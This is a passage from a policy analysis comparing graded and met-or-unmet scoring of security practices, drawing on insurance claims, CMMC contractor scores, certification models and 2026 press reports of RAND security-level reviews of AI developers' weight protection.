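| Update speed, bandwidth limits | The attacker has more time to exploit a flaw, or needs less time to copy data | The number of days or gigabits |
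| Detection software | The attacker has more places to hide | Share of machines covered |
| Incident response plans, training | Depends on what is missing | A grade with written definitions |

The case for grades is weaker in every row when the attacker is a patient state. RAND's strongest class of attacker can spend several years on one operation, which is enough time to try repeatedly and find the gaps, such as machines without detection software. A copy that takes 22 hours won't stop an attacker with months to spare, unless the company is likely to notice it. Even at a thousandth of a gigabit per second, copying a terabyte takes only 93 days. A common criminal may give up after a few failures and look for an easier victim, so partial coverage is much more useful at SL2 than at SL4 or SL5.

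### What insurance claims show

The most direct evidence on partial multifactor authentication comes from the insurance broker Marsh McLennan. Its *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023) matched organisations' answers to a security questionnaire with US insurance claims and notices of possible claims from November 2020 to November 2021. For each question, the analysts divided the claim rate among organisations that answered "no" by the rate among those that answered "yes". A ratio above 1 means that organisations with the safeguard had a lower claim rate.

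| Where the organisation requires a second factor | Ratio |
|---|---|
| All remote logins | 1.25 |
| All administrator accounts | 0.85 |
| Its most critical or sensitive data and systems | 0.84 |
| All three | 1.44 |

Marsh McLennan's figures support a weaker claim than its conclusion that multifactor authentication "has a strong positive impact only when implemented fully". Multifactor authentication's ratio of 1.44 is lower than those of the report's top ten safeguards, which range from 1.56 to 5.58. The report also gives no ratio for organisations that met exactly one or two of the three conditions, so it doesn't directly compare partial with full implementation. The questions also don't measure the share of accounts with a second factor.

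The ratios below 1 probably arise because organisations that protect administrators differ in other ways, such as being larger or more attractive targets, and surely not because the protection attracts thieves. The analysts looked at each safeguard in isolation, did not adjust for such differences, and gave no sample size.

They also discarded some detail that a graded scheme would keep. Where the questionnaire offered a range of answers, such as the percentage of devices covered, they chose a minimum and treated everything below it as "no". For one question about managing devices, "yes" meant 75 to 100 percent. An organisation that covered 75 percent of its devices therefore counted the same as one that covered all of them, so the results can't show whether covering the last quarter helped.

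Marsh McLennan has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells insurance broking and security advice, and it planned to use the results in its own model of insurance losses. Clients who believe half-finished safeguards are useless might buy more advice. But insurers already regarded multifactor authentication as one of the three most important safeguards, so a broker had little to gain from ranking it so low.

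Marsh's later analysis, *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), does measure degrees of coverage for endpoint detection, software that looks for intruders on individual computers. Each 25-percentage-point increase in the share of laptops and workstations with the software was associated with a further 10 percent fall in the likelihood of a breach. If those falls compound, an organisation with full coverage would be about 34 percent less likely to suffer a breach than one with none.

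That is the gradual pattern to expect from monitoring. However, we can't tell from one figure for every step whether the last step is worth more than the first. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports that the analysis covered thousands of organisations and that full deployment had the best results. The strength of a safeguard also mattered. Marsh found that organisations whose multifactor authentication resists phishing were 9 percent less likely to have a breach than those with weaker versions.

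### Why a safeguard can work for accounts but not for companies

The broker's weak result for multifactor authentication is puzzling because studies of individual accounts find a large effect. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies, cites research on Microsoft accounts in which a second factor cut the risk of compromise by 99 percent. The review suggests that companies may lose some of this benefit through inconsistent rollouts, or that the broker's clients may face more capable attackers.

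The coverage model shows how the first explanation could work. In a hypothetical company with 1,000 accounts, each account has a 1 percent chance of being compromised in a year without a second factor and a 0.01 percent chance with one.

| Accounts with a second factor | Chance that a thief compromises at least one account |
|---|---|
| None | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 66% |
| 97% | 33% |
| All | 10% |

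In this example, a safeguard that covers 90 percent of accounts and removes 99 percent of the risk to each account it covers would remove only about a third of the risk to the company. The numbers are invented, and many compromised accounts do no lasting harm, but the example shows that both findings could be right.

The review also reports the insurer Coalition's finding that policyholders with one unresolved critical vulnerability were 33 percent more likely to make a claim. One gap evidently mattered, but it was far from guaranteeing a breach. Most insurance claims presumably come from ordinary crime, so the increase could be much larger for a company targeted by a state.

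The review concludes from all 18 studies that how an organisation implements a safeguard seems to matter more than whether it has one. This supports recording more than "yes" or "no", but it is weaker support for the four grades in a scheme such as C2M2, because few of the studies tested anything like them. Eleven of the 18 studies came from industry, and most could show only correlations.

### When better scores go with more incidents

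A simple comparison of scores and incidents can suggest the opposite of the true relationship. Woods and Böhme warned in *SoK* (2021) that simple statistical relationships between security and harm produce spurious results. In a recent example, S&P Global (2026), which sells company ratings, scored 11,765 public companies from 0 to 100 on their disclosed information security programmes. Companies that disclosed at least one breach scored higher on average than those that reported none.

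One likely reason is that companies with good monitoring find and report more of their breaches. S&P Global warns that disclosure rules and reporting habits may influence the pattern. Another reason is that companies improve their security after an attack.

Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues (2026) measured that second effect in *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios*. They matched each of 102 US organisations that had disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 with one of similar size in the same industry that had not. They then counted how many of five broad security functions, such as protection and recovery, each organisation had products for.

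| Group | Average in 2018 | Average in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 1.54 | 2.42 |
| Not attacked | 1.51 | 1.93 |

The groups were almost identical before the attacks. A researcher who scored them only in 2022 and asked about past attacks would have found that the better-equipped organisations had suffered more attacks. Any useful test of a grading scheme must therefore record grades before incidents happen.

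Gandal, Moore and colleagues tried to solve this problem in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* (2023), using survey data from 993 Israeli firms. Each firm reported which of 20 safeguards it had and whether it had dealt with an attack, successful or not, in the past 12 months. In the unadjusted data, firms with more safeguards had more incidents.

The researchers then used an instrumental variable, something that affects a firm's security but should affect its incidents only through that security. Their variable was whether a firm said it had fully implemented government guidance from 2017. With this method, they estimated that each additional safeguard lowered the chance of an incident by 4.7 percentage points. The table shows their estimates for the firms most at risk, which were large, had high revenues, used cloud services and sold online.

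| How the researchers scored security | Weaker firm | Stronger firm | Estimated chance of an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of safeguards, out of 20 | 13 | 18 | Falls from 81% to 58% |
| All six basic safeguards in place? | No | Yes | Falls from 80% to 42% |

The estimates are imprecise (p = 0.09) and depend on the instrument. Firms careful enough to follow the guidance might also have been safer in ways the survey didn't record.

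The study comes closest to testing the two kinds of score on the same firms, because it uses both a count of safeguards, which gives credit for an incomplete set, and whether a firm has all six basics, which does not. But both estimated effects come from a single comparison. Firms that followed the guidance had about 5.8 percentage points fewer incidents, after adjustment for size and other characteristics. The researchers divided that difference once by the number of extra safeguards those firms had (1.24 on average) and once by how much likelier they were to have all six basics (15.4 percentage points). The larger effect for the six basics therefore doesn't show that a yes-or-no score tracks protection better.

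The survey also allowed only "yes" or "no" for each safeguard. It allowed "partial" for the government guidance, but the researchers grouped those answers with "none".

Cyber Essentials is a UK government certificate for basic protections. The NCSC says certified organisations are 92 percent less likely to make a cyber insurance claim, based on data from the provider of the free insurance that comes with the certificate. But The Record reported that just over 31,000 organisations held one, fewer than 1 percent of those eligible. Organisations that volunteer for it probably take more care than the rest, so the certificate may explain only part of the difference. An organisation either holds the certificate or doesn't, so the 92 percent figure also can't show whether meeting most of the requirements reduces claims.

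*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* describes an earlier study of Cyber Essentials that found an even higher figure. The study's researchers invented four companies and found that the scheme's safeguards fully or partly dealt with 98.5 percent of the 137 software flaws that could affect them. They counted partly and fully solved flaws together, assumed that companies install updates promptly, and picked flaws at random, whereas attackers choose the ones that suit them.

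No published study appears to have scored the same practices at the same firms with both grades and met-or-unmet judgments, then checked which scores better predicted incidents. The claims data give reasonable support to the idea that degrees of coverage and strength matter against ordinary attackers. They can't show which scoring method is better, and they provide very little evidence about state attackers.

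### What a scale loses when an assessor splits it in two

Statistics offers an argument for grades that doesn't depend on security data. Suppose that the true state of a practice varies between companies along a bell curve and has some correlation with later losses. If an assessor records only whether each company passes, that correlation shrinks. The psychologist Jacob Cohen drew attention to this cost in 1983. The correlation shrinks by the factor

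φ(z) / √(p(1 − p))

where p is the share of companies that pass, z is the position of the pass mark on a standard bell curve and φ(z) is the curve's height at that point. The top of the fraction is the covariance between the true state and the verdict, and the bottom is the verdict's standard deviation.

| Share that pass | Factor | Companies needed to detect the same link |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 1.6 times as many |
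| 25% or 75% | 0.73 | 1.9 times as many |
| 10% or 90% | 0.59 | 2.9 times as many |

A correlation of 0.30 would fall to 0.24 if half the companies passed and to about 0.18 if only a tenth did. The loss is just as large when nearly everyone passes, which is now common. *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (Risk & Insurance, 2025) reports that 91 percent of organisations in the broker's data had endpoint detection by 2025, so a yes-or-no question about it now does little to distinguish most of them from one another.

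Using four grades recovers most of the loss. If an assessor sorted companies into four equally sized groups and numbered them 0 to 3, the factor would be about 0.93.

However, this calculation assumes that losses fall steadily as the practice improves. If a thief needs only one gap, losses depend on whether the practice is complete, and the factor lowers the grade's correlation with losses instead of the verdict's. Even a perfect measurement of the practice would then correlate with losses only 0.80 times as strongly as the verdict if half the companies passed, or 0.59 times if a tenth did. The statistical case for grades is therefore good for bandwidth limits and poor for hardware keys.

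The other problem is noise. If two assessors would often give the same practice different grades, part of each grade reflects the assessor. Suppose again that losses fall steadily and half the companies pass. Four grades would then do worse than an error-free met-or-unmet verdict if the correlation between two assessors' grades fell below roughly 0.74. Assessors also disagree about where "met" begins, so real verdicts contain errors too, and the real threshold is probably lower. A scheme's operators could measure this correlation by having two assessors grade the same practices separately.

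Bias may do more harm than random disagreement. If every organisation exaggerated by the same amount, the grades would still rank them correctly. But the UK's National Audit Office found that departments with weaker security were particularly likely to overestimate their resilience. That narrows the gap between weak and strong organisations in self-assessed grades and makes them less useful for predicting incidents.

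### Why averaging grades is risky

"Largely implemented" is a better grade than "partially implemented", but the labels don't show how much better. Anyone who averages the grades has to assume how far apart they are.

Suppose two companies each grade their use of hardware keys at their two offices. Company A grades one office "fully" and the other "not", while Company B grades both "partially".

| Numbers for not, partially, largely, fully | Company A's average | Company B's average | Higher score |
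|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1.5 | 1 | Company A |
| 0, 60, 80, 100 | 50 | 60 | Company B |

Both sets of numbers preserve the order of the grades, but they rank the companies differently. Choosing between them requires knowing how much protection each grade provides.

The coverage model suggests that the steps between grades can add very unequal amounts of protection. The ISO/IEC 33020 bands for "largely achieved" and "fully achieved" have midpoints of 67.5 and 92.5 percent. If those were shares of accounts with keys, "largely achieved" would stop 2 percent of thieves who tried ten accounts, and "fully achieved" would stop 46 percent. "Partially achieved" would stop almost none. Numbering the grades 0 to 3 treats the step from "partially" to "largely" as equal to the step from "largely" to "fully", although the second step increases the share of thieves stopped by over 20 times as much.

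Researchers use such numbers anyway. *Alignment of Cybersecurity Incident Prioritisation with Incident Response Management Maturity Capabilities* (2024) gives the label "Proactive" a score of 4 and averages an organisation's scores across capabilities to create a baseline for later years. *Operationalizing Cybersecurity Governance for Mitigation Planning with Attack-Path Modeling and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts each practice's maturity level into a formula and uses the results in a simulation of attackers and defenders.

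An average is harmless as a rough sign of progress if every grade moves in the same direction. If some rise while others fall, whether the organisation seems to have improved may depend on the invented distances between grades. Reporting how many practices received each grade avoids this problem and takes little more space.

### A study that could settle the question

RAND's *Measuring cyber resilience at organisational level* reviewed 18 measurement approaches for the Netherlands, whose government lacks systematic insight into which interventions work best. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends pairing a maturity assessment with an independent measure of outcomes. It argues that if a maturity level correlates with nothing observable, it describes a company's documents rather than its capability.

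An insurer could run such a study on its customers. Assessors would visit each company and, for every practice, record the raw facts (such as 180 of 200 accounts), an implementation grade and a met-or-unmet judgment. A second assessor would repeat some of the visits without seeing the first scores. The insurer would count claims over the following year, and researchers would test which record best predicted them, using a plan they had published beforehand.

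Researchers testing whether partial grades track real protection would have to adjust for company size. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* describes a study of web hosting companies in which the number of addresses and domains a company managed explained 71 percent of the variation in abuse of its network. Dozens of security indicators explained only another 3 percent.

A randomised trial would be more convincing. Researchers could recruit companies with about 90 percent coverage, help a random half reach full coverage, and give the others the same amount to spend on their usual security work. They would follow the checklist in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* by choosing the main outcome in advance and analysing every company in its original group, including any that never reached full coverage. About 10 percent of the organisations in the broker's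 2023 data had a claim or notice in a year. The trial would need about 1,350 companies in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 10 to 7 percent.

There are far too few frontier AI developers for a trial of that kind, and thefts of weights are too rare. A developer could instead build a test network with 200 accounts, hide a dummy file of weights in it and hire teams to steal the file. The developer would randomly leave 0, 1, 6 or 20 accounts without keys and give some teams a few days and others several months.

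If the success rate jumped as soon as one account lacked a key, assessors should judge that practice as met or unmet. If it rose gradually, a grade or a percentage would be fairer. The developer could repeat the test with different bandwidth limits and with detection software on different shares of its machines. Hired teams can't match a state's best operations, so the results would be most reliable for SL3 and below. At SL4 and SL5, they would probably make partial coverage look safer than it is.

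## Whether partial grades weaken accountability

A grade can match the protection a practice provides and still do harm if it lets people leave the work unfinished. At the AI company where 180 of 200 people log in with hardware keys, "largely implemented" might be a fair grade year after year while the other 20 still log in without them. To hold the company accountable, someone outside the team must also be able to find out what is missing, who has to fix it and by when, and to act if the work isn't done.

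### How unfinished work can hide behind a grade

The word "partially" doesn't identify the 20 people without keys, the manager who should supply them or the deadline. An assessor can add such details, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO) did in *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). GAO compared DoD's plans for CMMC with seven elements of a sound strategy. It found six addressed and one only partially addressed, because DoD had not systematically assessed outside factors that could derail the programme, such as a shortage of private assessors. GAO recommended a remedy, and DoD agreed. DoD had already carried out all three recommendations from GAO's previous review of CMMC, in 2021.

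A total or an average can hide a failed practice. Under HITRUST's averaging, a domain can pass with three of its ten safeguards missing. DoD's contractor score starts at 110 and drops by one, three or five points for each unmet requirement, so a buyer who sees only the total can't tell which requirements are unmet.

A lenient pass mark lets organisations pass with requirements unmet, and having no pass mark may be worse. DoD said that its contractor scores would have no threshold for "passing", according to the legal newsletter PubKGroup. In a survey of 302 defence contractors reported by MeriTalk (2026), the average self-declared score was 51, which was 59 points short of a full score more than eight years after the deadline for implementing all 110 requirements.

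That is good evidence that a graded score can coexist with an unmet duty for years, but weaker evidence that the grading was to blame. If the same companies had answered "not met" and DoD had done nothing, the gaps could have lasted just as long. The average score was 33 in 2025, the first year it was positive, according to Washington Technology's *CMMC's paradox* (2026). Scores were therefore rising as compulsory outside assessments approached, although a survey of self-reported scores can't show how much of the rise was real.

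A partial grade can also become the target. C2M2 lets an organisation decide that "partially implemented" is enough, while the UK government's profiles accept "partially achieved" only for specified outcomes. The UK rule lowers the requirement for those outcomes but keeps it fixed, whereas an organisation using C2M2 can lower its own target whenever the work becomes difficult.

### What contractors declared and what auditors found

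Few official figures compare contractors' declarations with later assessments, and DoD does not appear to have published the two sets of scores side by side. The best official check is a 2019 audit by the DoD Office of Inspector General. The auditors selected 26 of the 12,075 contractors with DoD contracts worth $1 million or more, and tested the safeguards at nine of them.

Auditors found that contractors did not consistently implement the required safeguards. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study that compares seven US security regimes, lists missing multifactor authentication and poor protection of restricted information among the deficiencies (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025). The auditors did not choose the sample at random, so nobody can use it to estimate how many contractors had overstated their security.

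DoD's standard contract terms reflect the same doubt. Under a clause in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), any score a contractor gives itself has a confidence level of "Low", and government staff must conduct a "High" assessment.

Contractors have also become less sure of their own scores. MeriTalk reported that 65 percent of those that had submitted a score were very or extremely confident in it, down from 89 percent in 2025 and 94 percent in 2024. Perhaps companies preparing for an outside assessor looked harder at their evidence and found less than they expected. CyberSheath, which commissioned the survey, sells compliance services to contractors and so benefits from their doubts.

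In July 2026, DoD suspended the phase of CMMC that would have required outside assessments for many contractors from 10 November, according to Alspach (2026) in *CMMC*. Industry executives had warned that the requirement was driving small suppliers away, Stone (2026) reported in *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits*. Self-assessments continue, along with some evaluations by government staff.

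The pause has reopened the argument about strictness. Arrington (2026), a former DoD chief information officer, argued in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* against loosening the standard. Cummings (2026) reports in *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* that the universities' association believes more flexible requirements would make compliance easier. DoD received over 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and more than half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that a task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes by late October.

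### A false score that cost $4.6 million

One contractor's score did have consequences. The table lists the main events from the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. The company admitted the facts about its security and its score.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2018 | Start of a five-year period in which MORSECORP had not fully implemented all the requirements |
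| January 2021 | It reports a score of 104 to DoD |
| July 2022 | A private consultant tells it that the score is −142 |
| March 2023 | The government serves it with a subpoena |
| June 2023 | It corrects the score |
| March 2025 | The Department of Justice announces the $4.6 million settlement |

A company that scores 104 has lost six points, so it has between two and six unmet requirements. At −142 it has lost 252 points, and since no requirement is worth more than five, the consultant must have found at least 51 of the 110 unmet. DoD had the wrong score for 29 months, including 11 after the company learned of the error.

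The MORSECORP case was the first False Claims Act settlement based on a contractor's failure to promptly correct its own score after an outside assessor gave it a lower one, according to Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025). A company can therefore be liable for an inaccurate score as well as for an inaccurate "yes", at least when it reports the score to a paying customer. However, the payment can't be attributed to the score alone, because the settlement also covered other failures. MORSECORP had no consolidated security plans for three years, and it used an outside email host without making sure that the host met DoD's requirements.

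The score was also easy to check. It was a sum of met-or-unmet findings on a published list, so an outsider could repeat the assessment and get a comparable total. An undefined grade such as "largely implemented" would be much harder to reproduce.

The problem came to light through a whistleblower suit rather than a routine government check. The company's head of security, Kevin Berich, sued it and its chief executive under the law's whistleblower provisions, according to Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*. Berich received $851,000 of the settlement. The settlement was only the ninth since the Department of Justice began a campaign against cybersecurity fraud in 2021, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ's Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025), and the largest two were $11 million each. DoD relies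 on about 200,000 companies, so a contractor with a false score may have faced little risk of enforcement if no whistleblower came forward.

### How met-or-unmet verdicts blur responsibility

Neither "not met" nor "partially" specifies the missing item, an owner or a deadline. Repeating the verdict may not help either. The US Department of Health and Human Services has been rated "not effective" in its annual security evaluation six years in a row.

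A "met" score can be misleading when the assessor examines too little. The same department audits health organisations under HIPAA, the US law that protects patients' records. Mitch and colleagues report that in 2024 the department's inspector general found those audits too narrow to assess the protection of electronic records effectively. An organisation could pass such an audit and still have serious gaps in areas the auditors never examined. Narrowing the scope of a CMMC assessment carries a similar risk.

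Assessors can also issue a false pass in good faith. The payment card industry requires shops and banks to meet a security standard, and outside firms scan their networks for known flaws. Researchers who tested the scanners found that some missed such flaws, so companies with significant weaknesses received certificates. Those certificates would have given customers less warning than a partial grade such as "largely implemented".

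Organizations can make false declarations under either kind of scheme. The contractors in the 2019 audit had to implement every requirement, with no partial grades available, and still failed to do so. MORSECORP's contracts were just as strict.

Exceptions can weaken a strict rule without changing its wording. US agencies are supposed to use cloud services approved by the FedRAMP programme, but it could not keep up with demand, and some agencies used services it had not approved. GAO warned of a similar danger in CMMC, where DoD leaders can waive the requirements. Frequent waivers, it said, could undermine the programme's purpose of verifying that companies have implemented their safeguards. Fewer companies would have to be assessed, even though each requirement would still be scored as met or unmet.

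### Which parts of enforcement depend on the score

Mitch and colleagues identified four elements that a security regime needs for companies to comply: institutional capacity, security requirements, verification, and enforcement. Regimes weak in any of these had less compliance and more frequent gaps. The table gives one failure for each element and an assessment of whether a different type of score would have helped.

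| Element | Example of failure | Would the type of score matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional capacity | The number of HIPAA investigators fell by 30 percent from 2010 to 2023 while complaints and incidents rose | Slightly, since finer grades may take assessors longer |
| Security requirements | Officials did not update cybersecurity guidance for high-risk chemical plants for over a decade | Yes, since each grade needs its own definition, which someone must keep current |
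| Verification | HIPAA regulators relied mainly on self-assessments, then found widespread noncompliance when they began auditing | Very little, since any score is unreliable if nobody checks it |
| Enforcement | Some electricity companies did not fully follow voluntary industry standards, and a 2005 law added penalties | Partly, since a regulator needs a line between compliance and violation |

The type of score affects the requirements most, since a scheme with defined partial grades needs more detailed rules than a met-or-unmet scheme. Detailed rules leave less room for dispute, and one security manager told the researchers that they were easier to understand and follow. Other interviewees found them too rigid, and one expert warned that organisations may meet the listed requirements and assume they are secure.

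Penalties require a pass mark, but not every finding has to be scored as met or unmet. In several of the regimes, fines rise with the severity and extent of a violation. A regulator has little basis for setting the fine if the only finding is "not met", so grades would help, and the underlying numbers would help more.

Regulators seldom impose the heaviest penalties and more often require a remediation plan, which sets out the steps and timetable for closing each gap. Such a plan supplies most of what a grade alone lacks, and it works equally well for a practice graded "partially" and one judged "not met". The regulator then needs enough staff to check that the company has followed the plan.

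Little public data exists on how secure the regulated companies are, so the researchers could not conclude which regimes protect them best. The study also didn't compare types of score, and the last column of the table is an inference from the study's cases. Inspections should be easier to staff for frontier AI than under HIPAA, which covers more than a million organisations, far too many to inspect routinely. A regulator of frontier AI could send a team to each company every year.

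### When a coarser certificate tells the public more

The argument so far assumes that the company has to take part. If it can refuse, publishing a less detailed result may leave the public better informed. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) shows why with a mathematical model.

Suppose firms' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each firm knows its own quality, but the public doesn't. A certifier can measure quality exactly and wants to inform the public as well as possible. Applying takes each firm the same amount of time and trouble, which the model represents as a number of points of quality. A firm applies if certification would raise the public's estimate of its quality by at least that number.

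Suppose applying for certification costs a firm the equivalent of 40 points, and the certifier publishes exact scores. If a firm of quality 70 applied, the public would rate it at 70, leaving it with 30 after the cost. If it stayed out, the public would rate it at the average of the firms that stay out. In equilibrium these are the firms from 0 to 80, which average 40, so the firm does better by not applying. Only firms above 80 apply, and the public can't distinguish the rest from one another.

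If the certifier instead publishes only "pass", for firms above 50, firms that pass average 75 and the others average 25. The firm of quality 70 gets 75 − 40 = 35 by applying and 25 by staying out, so it applies. The public no longer learns exact scores, but it can now tell the better half of firms from the worse half.

A mixed scheme called "honors" grading does even better in this example. The certifier publishes exact scores for the best firms and a plain "pass" for those in the middle. At a cost of 40, the pass mark would be 40 and exact scores would start at 80.

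The public's error is measured as the average squared difference between each firm's true quality and the public's estimate. If c is the cost as a fraction of the scale, this average is 2c³/3 for exact scores, 1/48 for pass-fail and c³/6 for honours. The table shows the square root of each average as a typical error in points.

| Cost of applying | Exact scores | Pass-fail | Honours |
|---|---|---|---|
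| 10 | 80% apply, error 2.6 | 50% apply, error 14.4 | 90% apply, error 1.3 |
| 20 | 60% apply, error 7.3 | 50% apply, error 14.4 | 80% apply, error 3.7 |
| 30 | 40% apply, error 13.4 | 50% apply, error 14.4 | 70% apply, error 6.7 |
| 40 | 20% apply, error 20.7 | 50% apply, error 14.4 | 60% apply, error 10.3 |

For this distribution of quality, pass-fail beats exact scores only when the cost of applying exceeds about 31 points. For other distributions, pass-fail can also beat honours. The paper proves that whenever applying has a cost, the best choice is either pass-fail or honours, never exact scores.

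They expect the opposite when a government can compel firms to take part, because the certifier then gains nothing by withholding detail. Environmental labels fit this prediction. Only five of 174 voluntary labels in developed countries gave exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five compulsory labels gave fine or exact grades.

How well the model fits AI developers depends first on whether they can refuse to take part. Mitch and colleagues outline a compulsory regime for developers of high-risk models and a voluntary, industry-run certificate. Harbaugh and Rasmusen's argument for coarse results applies to the voluntary certificate but counts against a bare "pass" under the compulsory regime.

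Some of the other assumptions in Harbaugh and Rasmusen's model fit AI developers poorly. An assessment probably costs little for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training, and low costs favour detailed results in their model. Security assessors can't measure quality exactly. The public also knows the few leading developers by name and has different expectations of each. When Harbaugh and Rasmusen allow for such differences, several letter grades can be the most informative choice. A well-regarded firm may not bother to apply for a middling grade that a less trusted firm would value.

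Because the model assumes that each firm's quality is fixed, it can show which firms will let a certifier examine them, but not whether they will finish their security work afterwards. This is its most damaging assumption for a debate about accountability. The model also leaves the weakest firms uncertified under every scheme, and a thief who wants frontier weights may well target them first.

The model concerns only what the certifier publishes. A certifier could publish only "pass" and still give a regulator the findings on every practice. For AI weights, this would also be safer than publishing the findings, because a public list of half-finished safeguards would help thieves choose where to attack.

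Goel and Thakor, in *Information reliability and welfare*, offer a different explanation for coarse grades. They model a credit rating agency that cares about both investors and the companies it rates, and so wants to inflate ratings slightly. With only a few broad categories, the agency would have to inflate a rating by at least a whole category, which may be more than it is willing to risk. This may be the better model for CMMC, in which contractors choose and pay their assessors. It supports having few grades, though an assessor could still give the higher grade to a company just below the cutoff.

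### Timing how long gaps stay open

If partial grades weaken accountability, gaps graded "partially" should stay open longer than similar gaps recorded as "not met". No published study appears to have tested this. Researchers would need the dates when an assessor found each gap and when an outsider confirmed that it was closed. They would have to include gaps still open at the end of the study, since leaving these out would underestimate how long gaps stay open under every scheme. They should also count separately gaps that an organisation "closed" by obtaining an exception or moving a system out of scope.

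Comparing existing schemes would not settle whether partial grades weaken accountability, because CMMC contractors and UK government departments differ in their budgets and penalties as well as in how assessors score them. The pause in CMMC's outside assessments could allow a narrower test. Government staff are still evaluating some contractors, and DoD could publish the difference between each declared score and the assessed one. If that difference grew during the pause, it would suggest that checking matters more than the form of the score.

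An experiment could separate the effect of the label from that of the follow-up. A government could assess its departments as usual and tell each one exactly what was missing. It would randomly vary whether the report called an unfinished practice "partially achieved" or "not met" and, separately, whether the report named an official responsible for the gap and set a deadline.

The researchers would need to observe about 190 closed gaps to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the typical closing time from 12 months to eight. This estimate assumes that each gap closes independently at a steady rate. Gaps in the same department would tend to close together, so the researchers would actually need more.

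If deadlines sped up the remaining work and the label made no difference, a scheme could safely use partial grades as long as each had an owner and a deadline. If practices graded "partially achieved" stayed unfinished longer even with a deadline, that would be a strong reason to grade them "not met", however much protection they already provided.

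## How AI developers' weight security has been judged so far

On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic "at or just below" level 3 of RAND's five levels for protecting model weights. A company at level 3 should be able to keep out crime syndicates, but not skilled hackers working for a government. The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the reviews (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*), and Reuters could not verify the report.

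Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the White House's National Security Council and has researched how both companies protect their systems, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic disputed the characterisation of the assessments and said RAND had conducted them without access to Anthropic's internal systems.

### What "at or just below" could mean

Under a met-or-unmet rule, a company at SL3 passes and one just below that level fails. The press accounts don't make clear whether one company was at SL3 and the other below it, whether reviewers disagreed about the same company, or whether they were unsure about both. The reviewers may also have given credit for unfinished measures.

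Rosen's remark is clearer. "Not even fully" means the companies have done part of the work, and she does not consider that enough. But Faisal does not identify her as one of the reviewers, so her remark is a separate opinion and may not explain their rating.

The wording changed as other outlets repeated the story. *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic* (Georgakopoulos, 2026) kept the original meaning in Greek, and *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) kept it in English. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) used two different versions.

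| Where | Wording | Levels that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Faisal, article | At or just below level 3 | SL3 or nearly SL3 |
| Georgakopoulos | At the third level or slightly below it | SL3 or nearly SL3 |
| EconoTimes | Near level three, at or just below it | SL3 or nearly SL3 |
| Faisal, summary for search engines | At or below level 3 | SL3 or anything lower |
| Mehta, article | At or below Level 3 | SL3 or anything lower |
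| Mehta, summary | Below Level 3 | Anything lower than SL3 |

Mehta's summary leaves out the words "just" and "at", so a reader can't tell how close the companies were, and a company that might have passed appears to have definitely failed. The summary also calls level 3 "required", although RAND offers its levels as guidance.

These look like ordinary attempts to shorten an awkward phrase, and they show a practical weakness of in-between verdicts, which can become false when shortened. If the reviewers had written "SL3 not met, three measures unfinished", an editor could have cut either half and left a true statement.

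EconoTimes also points out that the level describes the companies and not their models. This is a limitation because RAND's levels describe the defences around particular weights, and a company may guard some weights better than others. Anthropic deliberately gives its more capable models much stronger protection. A single level for the whole company can't show which weights the reviewers had in mind.

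### How much access a reviewer needs

Anthropic's reply raises a fair question about how the reviewers reached their rating. At SL3, RAND asks for separate tests of each layer of defence, which require the company's cooperation. An outside reviewer might miss a safeguard that the company keeps secret, which would make the rating too low, or a copy of the weights that the company has forgotten, which would make it too high.

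However, a reviewer needs less access to fail a company than to pass it. RAND's SL3 list has several dozen items, plus everything on the SL1 and SL2 lists. A reviewer must check every item to conclude that a company is at SL3, but needs only good evidence that one is missing to conclude that it isn't, and that evidence might be public. If RAND had no inside access, a rating of "just below" could still be well founded, but "at" would be mostly a guess.

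On the larger point, that state hackers could probably steal the weights, Anthropic has said much the same thing itself.

### What Anthropic promises and what it leaves out

Anthropic protects its more capable models under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. Despite the similar name, ASL-3 is not RAND's SL3. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says these safeguards aim to make weights "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft, and lists the attackers it excludes from that aim. The table compares this list with the goal of RAND's SL3.

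| Attacker | RAND's SL3 | Anthropic's ASL-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercriminal groups | Covered | In scope |
| Insiders with access to systems that process the weights | Covered | Out of scope |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources and the ability to develop new attacks | Probably not covered | Out of scope |
| State programmes that specifically target the company | Not covered | Out of scope |

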